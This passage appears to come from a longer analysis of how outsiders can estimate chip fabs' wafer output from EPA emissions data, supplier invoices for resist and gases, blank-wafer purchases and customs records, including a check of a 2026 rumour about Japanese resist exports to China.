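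Fabs below the threshold send EPA no reports, but the national emissions inventory has to include them. *Industrial Processes and Product Use*, a chapter of EPA's draft inventory for 1990–2023, describes how the agency estimates their emissions from manufactured layer area:

manufactured layer area = wafer area × number of layers

EPA counts a chip's layers as the silicon base plus the layers of wiring above it, a narrower meaning than in counts of lithography steps. A 65 nm processor can have as many as 11 wiring layers, for a total of 12, though making it takes many more masks. A 130 nm chip with 8 wiring layers counts as 9. EPA assumes that memory chips have about half as many wiring layers as processors with the same feature size.

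For 2011 and 2012, EPA plotted the emissions of reporting fabs against their layer area and fitted a straight line through the origin. It used only fabs without equipment to destroy waste gas, and fitted separate lines for 200 mm and 300 mm wafers. The emissions were the total for seven fluorinated gases, converted to carbon dioxide equivalent, with nitrous oxide handled separately. If *A* is a fab's layer area and *E* its emissions, the ordinary least-squares slope of such a line is:

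slope = Σ(*A* × *E*) ÷ Σ(*A*²)

EPA then multiplied the slope by the layer area of the fabs that didn't report. It couldn't repeat this for 2013 and 2014 because it didn't have the factory database, so it assumed that non-reporting fabs accounted for the same share of emissions as in nearby years.

From 2015, EPA used a simpler ratio for each year and wafer size:

ratio = Σ*E* ÷ Σ*A*

It could now include fabs that destroy some of their waste gas, because there was enough information to estimate what those fabs would have emitted without doing so.

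The regression and the ratio of the totals give different answers unless every fab has the same emissions per unit of area. Suppose one fab has a layer area of 10 and emissions of 10, and another has a layer area of 30 and emissions of 60, in arbitrary units. The regression gives a slope of 1.9, while the ratio is 1.75, because the regression gives more weight to the large fab. The ratio is probably better for estimating a country's total output, since it reproduces the total for the fabs it came from.

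Both methods also assume that a fab with no output uses no gas, but test wafers and idle tools still use some. A line with an intercept would allow for this fixed use. Forcing the line through the origin tends to overestimate the output of a fab running well below capacity, because some of the fixed use is counted as gas used for production.

### Running the relation backwards

EPA goes from layer area to emissions. An analyst counting wafers would go the other way, using gas consumption in place of emissions:

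wafers = gas consumed ÷ (gas per unit of layer area × layers × area of one wafer)

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 0.0707 square metres, so a wafer with 12 layers has a layer area of 0.848 square metres. Suppose reporting fabs use 0.118 kg of a gas for each square metre of layer area, and another fab uses 51,000 kg in a year. At the same rate, that fab processes about 432,000 square metres of layer area a year, or 510,000 12-layer wafers. If its wafers have 9 layers, the estimate rises to about 679,000 wafers.

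Scaling gas use by the number of layers would improve on a single figure per wafer if gas use rises in proportion to layer count. Boyd's inventories allow a rough check. Between 130 nm and 65 nm, EPA's layer count rises 33%, from 9 to 12. In Boyd's figures, nitrogen trifluoride use per wafer rises only about 8%, from 146 to 157 g, while carbon tetrafluoride use rises 77%, from 7.9 to 14 g.

An analyst who applied gas use per layer at 130 nm to a 65 nm fab would therefore underestimate wafer output by 19% using the first gas and overestimate it by 33% using the second. Ignoring layers would have given a more accurate estimate from nitrogen trifluoride. These figures come from modelled wafers at only two nodes, so the errors at real fabs could be larger or smaller.

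The layer count is even less suitable for some of the wafers that matter most. A maker of 3D NAND can double the number of memory cells in the stack, and use much more gas, without adding any wiring layers. SMIC's 7 nm wafers have a similar problem, because patterning without EUV requires extra deposition and etching but doesn't add wiring layers to the finished chip. An analyst who used a ratio from fabs with EUV to estimate SMIC's output would probably count too many wafers.

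### Where the layer area comes from

EPA estimates each fab's layer area by multiplying its capacity by a utilisation rate and a layer count, any of which can be wrong. The capacity comes from a commercial database, the World Fab Forecast, and the layer count comes from an industry roadmap.

Capacity figures can describe what a fab will eventually be able to make. New 300 mm fabs typically take two to three years to reach design capacity, and those adding capacity in 2004 could run at only about 70% of their design capacity by the end of that year. EPA corrected for this when it estimated the share of the country's capacity that belonged to companies in its voluntary reporting scheme, which would otherwise have been about 5% too high.

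The utilisation rate comes from a US Census Bureau survey that includes firms that assemble chips as well as those that make them. For 2011 and 2012, EPA applied the average rate to every production fab and assumed that research fabs ran at 20% of capacity. Two production fabs of the same size would therefore have the same estimated layer area even if one was busy and the other half idle, which is the difference an analyst would want to detect.

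The layer counts come from editions of the roadmap published up to 2013. EPA plans to replace them with counts from the roadmap's successor, the IRDS. Matching the database to the emissions reports also introduces errors, and the agency recently corrected several matches affecting 2013 to 2017.

EPA's published error assumptions take 82% as the most likely utilisation, with limits of 70% and 89%, and assume that the roadmap overstates the layer count by up to one or two layers. The utilisation range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5%. For a chip listed at 12 layers, a range of 10 to 12 layers corresponds to about 4%. Together they give an error of about 6%, which seems too low for a single fab because it includes no error in the database's capacity figures and because EPA chose the utilisation range to describe an average over many fabs.

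Random errors in layer area would also bias the regression. If each fab's figure had an independent error of 20%, the slope would be about 4% too low on average, so an analyst who used it to estimate wafers from gas use would count about 4% too many. An error common to all the fabs does less harm. If the roadmap overstated every layer count by 10%, the estimated gas use per unit of layer area would be too low, but the analyst would multiply it by a layer count that was too high. The two errors cancel as long as the roadmap overstates the layer count of the fab being studied by the same 10%.

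### Emissions that are really purchases

Fabs calculate most of the emissions in EPA's data, usually by multiplying the gas they consumed by a default factor for the process type and wafer size, then subtracting what their equipment destroyed. A fab can instead test its exhaust stacks and develop its own factors.

The default emission factors may be convenient for counting wafers, although they are a weakness for climate purposes because two fabs with different recipes can report the same emissions. If a fab destroys no waste gas, an analyst who knows how it divided each gas between processes can use the factors to calculate roughly how much gas it consumed from the emissions it reported.

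Estimating gas use from emissions is harder when a fab treats its exhaust. Suppose a fab reports 20 units of emissions after destroying 80% of the gas. Without treatment, it would have emitted 100. If the true destruction rate was 75%, it would have emitted 80, and if it was 85%, about 133. An analyst who accepted the 80% figure would overestimate untreated emissions by 25% in the first case and underestimate them by 25% in the second, even before estimating wafer area.

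Totals in carbon dioxide equivalent also give little weight to nitrogen trifluoride, the main cleaning gas. Most of it breaks down during use, so it made up about a ninth of the emissions that EPA attributes to the electronics industry in 2023. An analyst should use the mass of each gas separately rather than the combined emissions that EPA used for its regression.

Changes in the default factors can look like changes in production when output is estimated from emissions as originally reported. Fabs began using updated factors for their 2014 emissions, which altered the trend from 2013 even if nothing had changed in the factories. EPA recalculated the earlier years to make them comparable.

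*Industrial Processes and Product Use* gives an uncertainty of ±6% for the electronics industry's total emissions in 2022, at 95% confidence, and marks the analysis as due for an update. This figure is weak evidence of the layer-area method's accuracy, because fabs that didn't report accounted for only about 5% of American chipmaking emissions in 2011 and 2012. A 50% error in EPA's estimate for those fabs would have changed the total by about 2.5%.

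The uncertainties for individual gases are larger. For fabs that do not treat their exhaust, the 95% ranges run from ±10% to ±29% with 200 mm wafers and from ±16% to ±36% with 300 mm wafers, depending on the gas. These ranges combine errors in consumption and emission factors. EPA's account of the regression doesn't include an R², the usual measure of how closely the points follow the line, so there is no published figure for how much gas use per unit of layer area varies between fabs.

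### Testing the method on real companies

The obvious test is to calculate use per wafer in one year for a company that publishes both its material use and its wafer output, then see how well that figure predicts output in later years. If a company used 1,000 tonnes of a gas to make 10 million wafers in the first year, it used 100 g per wafer. If it used 1,210 tonnes in the second year, that rate would predict 12.1 million wafers. If the company then reported 11 million, use per wafer rose to 110 g and the prediction was 10% too high.

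There is no such back-test to report for TSMC, UMC, SK hynix or any other chipmaker. It is therefore unknown how much use per wafer changes from year to year at a real company. That figure would probably be the most useful addition to this subject.

Sustainability reports can show how gas use relates to wafer output only if they give the weight of a named material and the number of wafers for the same fabs and years. Emissions alone are not enough, because better exhaust treatment lowers them without changing purchases. A company-wide total could also change because the company shifted toward more advanced wafers, even if every recipe stayed the same. A figure per wafer layer is a sensible way to track efficiency, but converting it to a number of wafers requires the company's own layer count.

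The closest thing to a back-test comes from EPA's older voluntary scheme, in which chipmakers reported emissions through a third party that combined their figures. For each year from 1996 to 1999, EPA divided the companies' total emissions by their estimated layer area. *Industrial Processes and Product Use* says the results varied relatively little, with a relative standard deviation "for the average" of 5%. If that is the standard error of the four-year average, single years varied by about 10%.

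Either figure is encouraging for national estimates. Differences between fabs partly cancel in a group total, and an analyst who knew the average ratio could have estimated the group's layer area in a typical year to within 5% or 10%. But the companies estimated emissions by various methods and documented them unevenly, EPA had to estimate the layer area, and the data cover only four years.

The period was also unusually stable, because EPA believes the companies made no significant effort to cut emissions before 2000. Once they began, the old ratio of emissions to layer area no longer held. EPA had no annual measurements for companies outside the scheme, so it assumed their emissions per unit of layer area fell in a straight line between 1999 and 2011. An analyst using a 1990s ratio would also have lacked the measurements needed to update it each year.

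EPA could run a much better test with its own files. The current rule requires each facility to report the fluorinated gases it consumed, the diameter of the wafers each fab makes and the total area of silicon processed in the year. Dividing that area by the area of one wafer gives a wafer count. For example, a fab that reported 36,050 square metres of 300 mm wafers processed about 510,000 wafers.

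Facilities have reported emissions separately for each fab since 2014. EPA could calculate gas use per wafer for half of the fabs, predict the output of the other half from their gas use, and compare the predictions with the reported area. It could then use one year's ratios to predict the next year's output. These tests would show how much the ratio varies between fabs and over time, without needing the database, the utilisation survey or the roadmap. Outsiders could run them only if EPA released the fab-level figures, and companies are likely to regard some of those figures as confidential.

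### Whether the records will continue

In September 2025 the agency proposed to permanently remove 46 of the reporting programme's 47 categories, including electronics manufacturing (EPA, 2025).

The existing rule stayed in force while the agency considered the proposal. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for reports on 2025 from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and changed nothing else. Steven Jones reported in EarthTimes that the proposal was still not final on 13 October (*EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*, 2026).

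Lyon (2026) writes on an Environmental Defense Fund blog that EPA has also failed to release the national inventory two years in a row, and that a research centre at the University of Maryland has produced its own report. If the proposal becomes final, fabs would no longer have to report their gas use and wafer area to EPA. The reports EPA already has would still be enough for a back-test, but the ratios of gas use to wafer area would become less useful with each new process node.

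## What supplier invoices show and which suppliers they miss

EPA's records cover only American fabs and some of their gases, and companies may soon stop filing them. Suppliers keep records wherever they sell, to collect payment and trace defects. These records are far more detailed than any published total, but an analyst can use only the ones that suppliers are willing to share.

### What a delivery record contains

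A delivery record for photoresist normally gives the product code, the lot number, the number and size of the bottles, the date and the receiving site. The invoice adds the price and the company that pays, whose address may differ from the receiving site's. If a bad batch ruins wafers, the supplier can use the lot number to find the other bottles from that batch.

Gas suppliers usually own their cylinders and take them back for refilling. A supplier that weighs the returned cylinders knows how much gas is left in them (the heel), so it can work out the fab's consumption without the fab's help, apart from any change in the fab's stock.

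The product code is the most useful entry on a resist invoice. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, the largest resist maker, describes its resists as made to order for each customer's process in its annual report, *統合レポート 2026* (2026). In *彤程新材转型*, a profile of the Chinese resist maker Red Avenue, 皂见 (2026) reports that suppliers in effect win the right to sell one product for one production line at one customer. Even on the same line, different layers may need different formulas. A code can therefore identify the line, and sometimes the layer, that a bottle is for.

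If a fab uses a resist on only one layer, the analyst doesn't need to know how many layers the wafer has. At one 0.5 ml coat per wafer, 50 litres of such a resist is enough for 100,000 wafers. A layer-specific code removes the uncertainty in the number of coats, which was about 22% in the earlier estimate for logic wafers. The supplier could probably also reduce the uncertainty in the volume per coat, since its engineers help customers set up the process and are likely to know that volume.

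Company totals are much less informative. Red Avenue's (彤程新材) filing *关于公司2026年半年度主要经营数据的公告* (2026) reports sales of 12,795 tonnes of "electronic chemicals" in the first half of 2026, a total that combines chip resist, display resist and solvents. Chip resist brought in RMB 290 million, according to 中财网's *彤程新材光刻胶放量 半导体国产替代加速* (2026). This is about 42% of electronic chemicals revenue, but almost certainly a tiny share of the weight. Red Avenue also sold 593 tonnes more than it produced, so some of the material came from stock or from other producers.

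A fab that wants to hide production can alter its own invoices but not the seller's copies, which also have to match the seller's production, shipping and tax records. To hide its purchases, the fab would need the seller's help or a seller whose records inspectors cannot get.

### Who sells the materials

Six companies supplied about 84.6% of the world's chip photoresist in 2024, according to MarketPublishers, which sells market research. The leading producers are Japanese, American and South Korean.

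Tokyo Ohka Kogyo puts its share of all chip resist at 26.1%. By volume, it sold 29.3% of EUV resist in 2025, 33.3% of krypton-fluoride (KrF) resist, and 25.3% of the g-line and i-line resists that fabs use on their oldest lithography machines. It ranked first in all of these. In argon-fluoride (ArF) resist, including the immersion kind, it ranked fourth with 14.4%.

Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* puts the combined share of three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu, at about 90% of the EUV resist market. This is slightly too high to fit the other estimate, which gives the largest company 29.3% and so limits any three companies to 87.9%. The two estimates may use different measures, such as volume and revenue. Either way, Japan's cooperation alone would cover most EUV resist, and adding the United States and South Korea would cover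 most of the other advanced kinds.

Gas production is more widely spread. Large producers of nitrogen trifluoride include SK Specialty and Hyosung in South Korea, Kanto Denka in Japan, Merck in Germany, and Peric in China, which also makes tungsten hexafluoride. The main slurry suppliers include Entegris in the United States; Fujifilm, Resonac and Fujimi in Japan; Merck in Germany; and Anji in China. Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany could probably supply records for most of the slurry sold outside China, but they could not supply records of what Chinese fabs buy from Peric or Anji.

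A company's cooperation can be more useful than its home government's. For example, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo is investing in plants in South Korea, so its resist may reach a Korean fab without crossing a border, but the sale would still appear in the group's accounts.

### Why concentration does not make the records complete

When a few companies dominate a market, an analyst has to persuade fewer suppliers to share their records. But those suppliers' share of the world market may be very different from their share of one fab's purchases. Suppose an analyst has the records of the six largest resist makers and estimates each fab's total purchases by dividing the recorded amount by 0.846, the six companies' combined share of the world market. This would underestimate wafer output by 29% for a fab that buys 60% of its resist from them, and overestimate it by 18% for a fab that buys all of it from them.

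This share should at least change slowly for an individual fab. 皂见 reports that a new resist usually takes 12 to 36 months to gain approval on a customer's line, from laboratory tests through production trials. If the resist fails on any important measure, the supplier may have to change the formula and start again. An analyst who learned a fab's mix of suppliers could probably rely on it for a year, but not for five years.

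The missing purchases are also unlikely to be random. A fab that expects sanctions or inspections has the most reason to buy from suppliers that won't share their records, and it may well be making the wafers that most interest the analyst. But resist for the finest layers is the hardest to source, so a fab may have to keep buying it from foreign suppliers long after it has stopped doing so for the other layers.

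### The shift to Chinese suppliers

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) listed photoresists among the advanced materials that China could get only from the United States and its allies. That is no longer quite true, since Red Avenue now makes three immersion resists in volume, according to 中财网. Domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market is harder to establish.

The closest thing to an official figure comes from China's electronic materials industry association, quoted by the broker Founder Securities in a research note that 金融界 covered in *方正证券：光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段* (2026). 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026), which also summarizes broker research, gives a higher share for the oldest resists. For Red Avenue alone, TrendForce repeats a claimed figure for KrF resist that is several times the one in 中财网's company summary.

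| Resist | All Chinese makers, industry association | All Chinese makers, broker research | Red Avenue alone, 中财网 | Red Avenue alone, TrendForce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 20–25% | over 30% | over 35% | – |
| KrF | about 3% | – | over 10% | over 40% |
| ArF | under 1% | under 1% | – | – |

These figures can't all be right, because one Chinese company cannot hold more of a market than all Chinese companies together. Red Avenue's revenue gives a rough check. 中财网 puts China's chip resist market at RMB 5.6 billion in 2024 and expects it to grow 15.5% a year, which would make it about RMB 7.5 billion in 2026. With revenue of RMB 290 million for half a year, Red Avenue is on course for about 8% of that. If it also had 40% of KrF sales, KrF would have to be less than a fifth of the market, even if Red Avenue sold no other resist. That seems unlikely. The association's figures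 look too low, because they leave little room for Red Avenue's sales and even less for its Chinese competitors. They may be older.

The share assumed for Chinese suppliers has a large effect on the estimate. If foreign suppliers' records of KrF resist account for 100,000 wafers, the corrected total is about 103,000 with a Chinese share of 3%, 111,000 with 10%, and 167,000 with 40%.

The sources agree that Chinese suppliers' share of ArF resist, the more important figure for advanced wafers, is below 1%. Foreign suppliers' records would therefore cover nearly all the ArF resist that Chinese fabs buy, including what SMIC uses for its 7 nm wafers. That coverage may shrink as Chinese suppliers grow. Red Avenue's revenue from ArF resist and anti-reflective coatings nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, according to 中财网's August summary. 中财网's October summary, *彤程新材光刻胶全链条突破 12英寸占比超50%驱动高增长*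 (2026), gives growth of nearly 300%, which would mean revenue nearly quadrupled.

Other Chinese suppliers are at different stages. TrendForce reports that Hengkun supplies lithography materials to Chinese fabs making logic chips below 14 nm and 3D NAND with more than 128 layers, and that it plans about 500 tonnes of KrF and ArF capacity. Shanghai Sinyang sells some KrF resist for older processes and received RMB 11 million in government subsidies for resist development in 2025, according to *フォトレジストに露光装置…中国の半導体サプライチェーン〈国産化総力戦〉で日本メーカーが迫られる踏み絵* (杉本, 2026). Red Avenue has begun mass-producing hard polishing pads, but customers are still testing its soft pads. Chinese materials makers in general are speeding up their investment in advanced products, according to *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026).

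Factory capacity does not seem to limit Red Avenue's growth. The company designed its Shanghai plant to make 1,000 tonnes of chip resist a year, including 300 tonnes of ArF resist, but produced about 141 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025, or 18.8% of capacity for that period. 皂见 attributes this mainly to slow approvals. About 30% of nearly 200 projects to replace foreign products had reached production trials or commercial use.

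With so much spare capacity, Chinese suppliers could gain share quickly once customers approve their products. If their share of ArF resist rose from 1% to 20%, foreign suppliers' sales of it to China would fall 19% even if wafer output stayed the same. 金融界 also reports that major Chinese chipmakers are adjusting their processes to suit domestic resists, which could change the amount of resist used per wafer at the same time as chipmakers switch suppliers.

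Published tonnages do little to fill the gap. Red Avenue's Shanghai output corresponds to 188 tonnes a year. At 0.5 ml a coat and roughly 1 kg a litre, that would be enough for 376 million coats, over 70% of ASML's estimate of the world's wafer exposures in 2024. Red Avenue's real share is far smaller. Much of its resist is probably older or thicker types that take several millilitres a coat, and at 4 ml a coat, 188 tonnes is enough for only 47 million coats. ASML's total may also leave out some older production.

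Supplier records available outside China may also come to cover less of the market. 杉本 says Japanese suppliers must choose between blending in as "domestic" producers in China and leaving the market. If a Japanese company made resist in China, its head office would probably still know what the subsidiary sold, but Chinese law might prevent it from sharing the details. If the company left, Chinese competitors would take over its sales.

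### Distributors, gas plants and contracts

When a supplier sells through a distributor, the supplier's invoice gives the distributor's address, and only the distributor knows which fab received the goods. An analyst who collects records from both could also count the same goods twice. Advanced resist is easier to trace, because a supplier that tailors a product to one production line knows who uses it. Standard gases are harder to trace because a distributor can sell them to a chip fab or a display factory.

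Large fabs often get nitrogen, oxygen and other bulk gases by pipe from a plant on or beside the site, so there may be no deliveries to count. Meter readings from the industrial gas company that runs the plant would show how much gas the fab uses, but much of that gas keeps the fab clean and its tools running, regardless of output. On-site production matters more for wafer estimates if it replaces a process gas. For example, a fab that starts cleaning its deposition chambers with fluorine generated on site from hydrogen fluoride would buy less nitrogen trifluoride even if it made just as many wafers.

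A fab with a long-term contract may pay for more material than it uses. If it agrees to pay for at least 80 tonnes of a gas a year but uses only 60, an analyst working from payments would overestimate its output by a third. Delivery records avoid this error if the supplier keeps the unused gas. Under some contracts, the supplier owns a stock of material at the fab and sends an invoice only when the fab takes some. Those invoices follow consumption more closely than ordinary deliveries do.

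Confidentiality may be the biggest obstacle to collecting these records. A full set of invoices would give competitors a good idea of a chipmaker's output and some idea of its recipes, so supply contracts usually restrict what the supplier can disclose. Suppliers also depend on their customers' trust. A Tokyo Ohka Kogyo executive credits that trust for the detailed feedback from chipmakers that the company uses to develop new products. The company made 20.5% of its 2025 sales, or about ¥49 billion, in China, and it might lose those sales if it gave Chinese customers' records to a foreign government.

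Suppliers might agree more readily to report combined figures through a third party, as American chipmakers did with their emissions in the 1990s. But a total for all resists would lose the product codes, which are the main reason to want invoices. Totals by resist type and country would be a reasonable compromise, although an analyst could not use them to study a single fab.

### When the delivery address is the wrong place

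Even a complete and accurate delivery record shows only where the goods arrived. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes the clearest example, a pair of linked SMIC buildings, only one of which is under US sanctions.

Suppose the unrestricted building's operator buys enough immersion resist for 3.5 million coats and says the building makes only 28 nm wafers. At an illustrative 10 coats per wafer, that is enough for 350,000 wafers. 金融界 gives more than 35 immersion layers for a 7 nm wafer, so the same resist could instead cover about 100,000 wafers at 7 nm. The resist can stay in the building named on the invoice, because the overhead track can bring wafers there from the restricted building.

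Buyers can also move goods after delivery. Patel and colleagues point out that a supplier can deliver machines to a warehouse, from which the buyer can take them to any fab. Bottles of resist are much easier to carry than machines, provided they stay cold. SMIC's buildings are not the only case either. Pengjin, which is not on the US restricted list, was building a fab across the street from the restricted chipmaker PXW, and Pensun, also unlisted, has a fab next to one of SMIC's.

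The safest response is to calculate one mass balance for all the buildings that could share wafers or materials. That gives a reliable total but does not show how much of the work took place in the restricted building. Product codes may help with this. If an unrestricted fab that claims to make 28 nm chips orders a resist developed for a 7 nm layer, the order is suspicious whatever the quantity.

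### Counting blank wafers instead

Purchases of blank silicon wafers are the obvious rival to all these records, because the analyst needs no recipe, layer count or dose to interpret them. The remaining corrections are for stock, tests and scrap:

wafer output = (blanks bought − increase in stock) × share used for products × share that finish

Suppose a fab buys 600,000 prime wafers, the highest grade of blank, and adds 30,000 to its stock. If it uses 95% of the rest for products and 96% of those survive processing, it finishes about 520,000 wafers. If the analyst knows only that 90% to 98% are used for products and 92% to 98% of those survive, output lies between 472,000 and 547,000. Even this range is much narrower than an outsider could get from resist or slurry.

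Fabs also buy cheaper test wafers, which they use to check tools or fill empty places in a batch. A specialist can strip the films from a used test wafer and polish it so that the fab can use it again. This reuse can distort an output estimate based on all blank wafers purchased. Suppose a fab needs 500,000 prime wafers a year for products and runs 100,000 tests, each on one wafer. If it uses each test wafer once, it buys 600,000 blanks. If it uses each one five times, it buys 520,000, which is 13% fewer for the same output. Invoices usually distinguish prime wafers from test wafers, so an analyst with the invoices can avoid most of this error.

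Five companies have long made most of the world's 300 mm blank wafers: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. But Chinese companies such as National Silicon Industry Group and Eswin can now each make several hundred thousand a month. China is therefore much closer to supplying its own blanks than its own ArF resist, so foreign sales records miss more of the blanks its fabs use than of the resist.

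In 2025, the area of silicon wafers shipped worldwide grew by 5.8%, according to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, while the chip resist market grew by 12.7% in value and the company's own sales by 17.9%. Higher prices and a shift towards wafers with more layers probably explain much of the difference. An analyst who used the resist market's revenue to estimate growth in wafer output would have overestimated it by about seven percentage points.

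A count of blanks cannot distinguish between 28 nm and 7 nm wafers, but records of other materials can help. Suppose the fab that finished 520,000 wafers also used enough immersion resist for 7.7 million coats, with 10 coats on each 28 nm wafer and 35 on each 7 nm wafer. These figures imply 100,000 wafers at 7 nm and 420,000 at 28 nm. If the count of blanks gave a total 5% too high, the 7 nm estimate would fall to about 90,000. If the resist figure were 20% too high, the estimate would rise by 62%, to about 162,000, because most of the resist went onto 28 nm wafers. With a resist that the fab used only on a 7 nm layer, the same 20% error would change the estimate by only 20%.

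Gas and slurry records are useful mainly as checks on the resist figure, since a fab that switched resist suppliers would probably not change its gas and slurry suppliers at the same time. Resist records can also reveal production that records of blank wafer sales miss. If a fab bought all its blank wafers from Chinese suppliers, it would disappear from foreign wafer makers' accounts, but for now its ArF resist purchases would probably still appear in Japanese resist makers' accounts.

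## What customs data show about imports of resist and gases

Customs officers record the weight, value and origin of resist and gases that cross a border, and most governments publish the totals, so analysts can use them even when suppliers keep their invoices confidential. The totals exclude what a country makes for its own use, such as the growing output of Chinese resist makers. They are also grouped by tariff code, and the codes rarely match the materials an analyst wants to count.

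### How tariff codes group the materials

Most countries base their tariff codes on the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. Each country can add its own digits to divide a category further, so the longer codes differ between countries.

Photoresist belongs to heading 3707, "chemical preparations for photographic uses", which also includes photocopier toner and film developer. It is included because Canada Border Services Agency's *Customs Tariff* (2018) defines "photographic" broadly, by the process in which "visible images are formed, directly or indirectly, by the action of light" or other radiation, and this covers resist on a wafer as well as camera film.

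The table shows the subdivisions that matter most for resist. The Chinese and Korean entries come from Treayo, a website that compiles tariff schedules, and the Japanese ones from the export list of Japan's customs service.

| Country | Code | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3707100001 | 不含银的感光乳液剂 | Silver-free light-sensitive emulsions |
| China | 3707100090 | 其他感光乳液 | Other light-sensitive emulsions |
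| China | 37079010 | 冲洗胶卷及相片用化学制剂 | Chemicals for developing film and photographs |
| China | 37079020 | 复印机用化学制剂 | Chemicals for photocopiers |
| China | 3707909010 | 光刻胶 | Photoresist |
| China | 3707909090 | 其他摄影用化学制剂 | Other photographic chemicals |
| Japan | 3707.10-000 | 感光性の乳剤 | Sensitising emulsions |
| Japan | 3707.90-000 | その他のもの | Other |
| Korea | 3707901010 | "For making semiconductor" | – |
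| Korea | 3707901020 | "For manufacturing organic light-emitting diodes(OLED)" | – |
| Korea | 3707901090 | "Other" | – |

Korea's customs codes are more useful than China's or Japan's because they separate chip materials from display materials. China has a code for photoresist but does not divide it between chips, displays and circuit boards. Japan has no export code for resist. None of the three countries separates resists by wavelength, so the totals combine ArF resist for a 7 nm layer with resist for a 1990s process.

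The Chinese code may also cover more than resist. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2024) published a question in which an importer placed anti-reflective coatings and liquid polyimide precursor, which hardens into an insulating film, in the photoresist category. Duties may also lead importers to declare other products as photoresist. Treayo lists an 8% duty on silver-free emulsions and none on photoresist, so an importer whose product could pass as either has a reason to choose photoresist.

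Gases are harder to isolate. At the six-digit level, nitrogen trifluoride shares code 2812.90 with sulphur hexafluoride, which electricity companies use in switchgear, and tungsten hexafluoride shares 2826.19 with the fluorides of many other metals. Dichlorosilane enters China under 28539090, a catch-all code whose heading also covers distilled water and compressed air. Polishing slurry could be classified as a polish (3405) or a miscellaneous chemical preparation (3824), depending on its composition and how each customs service interprets the rules.

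Governments also revise their customs codes. Japan Customs' *NACCS用品目コード（2026年1月1日適用開始分）* includes 2853.90-010 and 2853.90-090 among the codes that took effect at the start of 2026. When a country splits one code into two, anyone who tracks only one of the new codes will see a false drop in trade.

### The resist rumour of June 2026

In late June 2026, posts on Chinese social media claimed that Japan's four big resist makers had stopped taking new orders from China and had withdrawn their engineers. A July commentary, 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓* (2026), reported that China had imported 21,100 tonnes from Japan under customs code 3707909010 between January and May, slightly more than in the same months of 2025. It still concluded that Japan was withholding the advanced grades, claiming that new orders for ArF resist had almost ceased and that the little still clearing customs came from older orders.

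Nine days later, 石燕红's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026) gave different figures from the same customs service: 1,622, 1,495, 1,958, 1,910 and 1,939 tonnes for the five months, a total of 8,924 tonnes. The monthly series seems more trustworthy because anyone can check each month's figure. The larger figure might be China's imports from every country, though this is only a guess. Japan would then have supplied 42% of the weight, which is not far from the 52.8% share of the value of China's photosensitive chemical imports that 爱集微, a Chinese chip-industry news site, reported for Japan in 2023. Both totals come from commentators rather than an official publication.

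石燕红 took the steady tonnage as evidence that the rumour was false. It is good evidence against a general halt before June, but customs data through May can't show whether suppliers refused orders in late June. 东方财富网's *日本JSR光刻胶交货周期据悉从约三个月延长至四个月* (2026) reports that JSR's delivery time for resist has grown from about three months to four. Even at three months, refusing an order in late June would reduce imports only from late September. Customs data also don't include orders, so the claim about ArF orders needs another source, and the only one 愛傳媒 names is a financial blog.

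According to the rumour, imports of "semiconductor-grade" resist were 69.2 tonnes in January, zero in February and 42.1 tonnes in March, a fall of 95%. The Chinese customs code doesn't separate resist by grade, so these figures can't have come from its published totals.

Other evidence counts against a complete halt. According to 石燕红, neither the four companies nor the Japanese trade press reported one, and Japan's chief cabinet secretary had denied a similar rumour in December 2025. A slowdown in shipments of advanced grades is more plausible. 愛傳媒 describes a November 2025 rule change that required case-by-case approval for ArF and EUV resist and lengthened reviews from 30 days to 90. 石燕红 says Japan has never banned resist exports, which could be true even if licences now take three times as long.

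### Testing the tonnage

By a rough calculation, only a small share of this trade can be chip resist. The calculation assumes, for illustration, that each wafer needs 40 coats of 1 ml each. At about 1 kg a litre, 21,100 tonnes would be enough for about 530 million wafers in five months, and 8,924 tonnes for about 223 million.

The world makes far fewer wafers than that. The industry association SEMI put silicon wafer shipments at about 12.3 billion square inches in 2024, and growth of 5.8% brings the 2025 total to about 13 billion. That equals about 119 million 300 mm wafers a year, or 49 million in five months. The larger tonnage would coat all the wafers from those five months almost eleven times, and the smaller four and a half times.

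If Chinese fabs processed a third of the world's silicon and bought all their resist from Japan, they would need about 660 tonnes in five months, or 7% of the smaller total. Even if they used three times as much resist per wafer, chips would account for less than a quarter of that total.

Display factories probably use much of the rest. They coat large sheets of glass, and a common size, 2.2 by 2.5 metres, has the area of 78 wafers. Circuit-board makers also use light-sensitive liquids, and anti-reflective coatings and polyimide may account for some of the weight. Published totals don't show how much each contributes.

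An end to ArF shipments would therefore barely affect total imports. If a tenth of the 660 tonnes were ArF resist, a halt would reduce imports by about 13 tonnes a month, or 0.7%, while the monthly totals that 石燕红 gives vary by more than 450 tonnes.

The rumour's figures are also implausible. A 95% fall to 111.3 tonnes implies imports of about 2,230 tonnes in the first quarter of 2025. At 40 ml per wafer, that is enough for 56 million wafers, but the whole world used only about 30 million in an average quarter that year. Whoever calculated the fall may have compared a narrow category in 2026 with a much broader one in 2025.

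ASML's figure of 525 million wafer exposures in 2024 also looks too low to cover all lithography for the full year. It works out to fewer than five exposures per silicon wafer, when even old, simple chips need ten or more. The true world total must be several times higher, so a hidden production line would make up a much smaller share of a country's lithography than the 9% calculated from ASML's figure.

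### What unit prices reveal about grade

Dividing the value of imports by their weight gives a unit price, which might indicate the grade of resist because advanced resist costs far more than display resist. 爱集微 reports that China imported $982 million of photosensitive chemicals from Japan in the first nine months of 2024, or about $109 million a month. Dividing that by the 2026 average of 1,785 tonnes a month gives roughly $61 a kilogram, but the two figures are from different years, and the value may cover more products than the photoresist code does.

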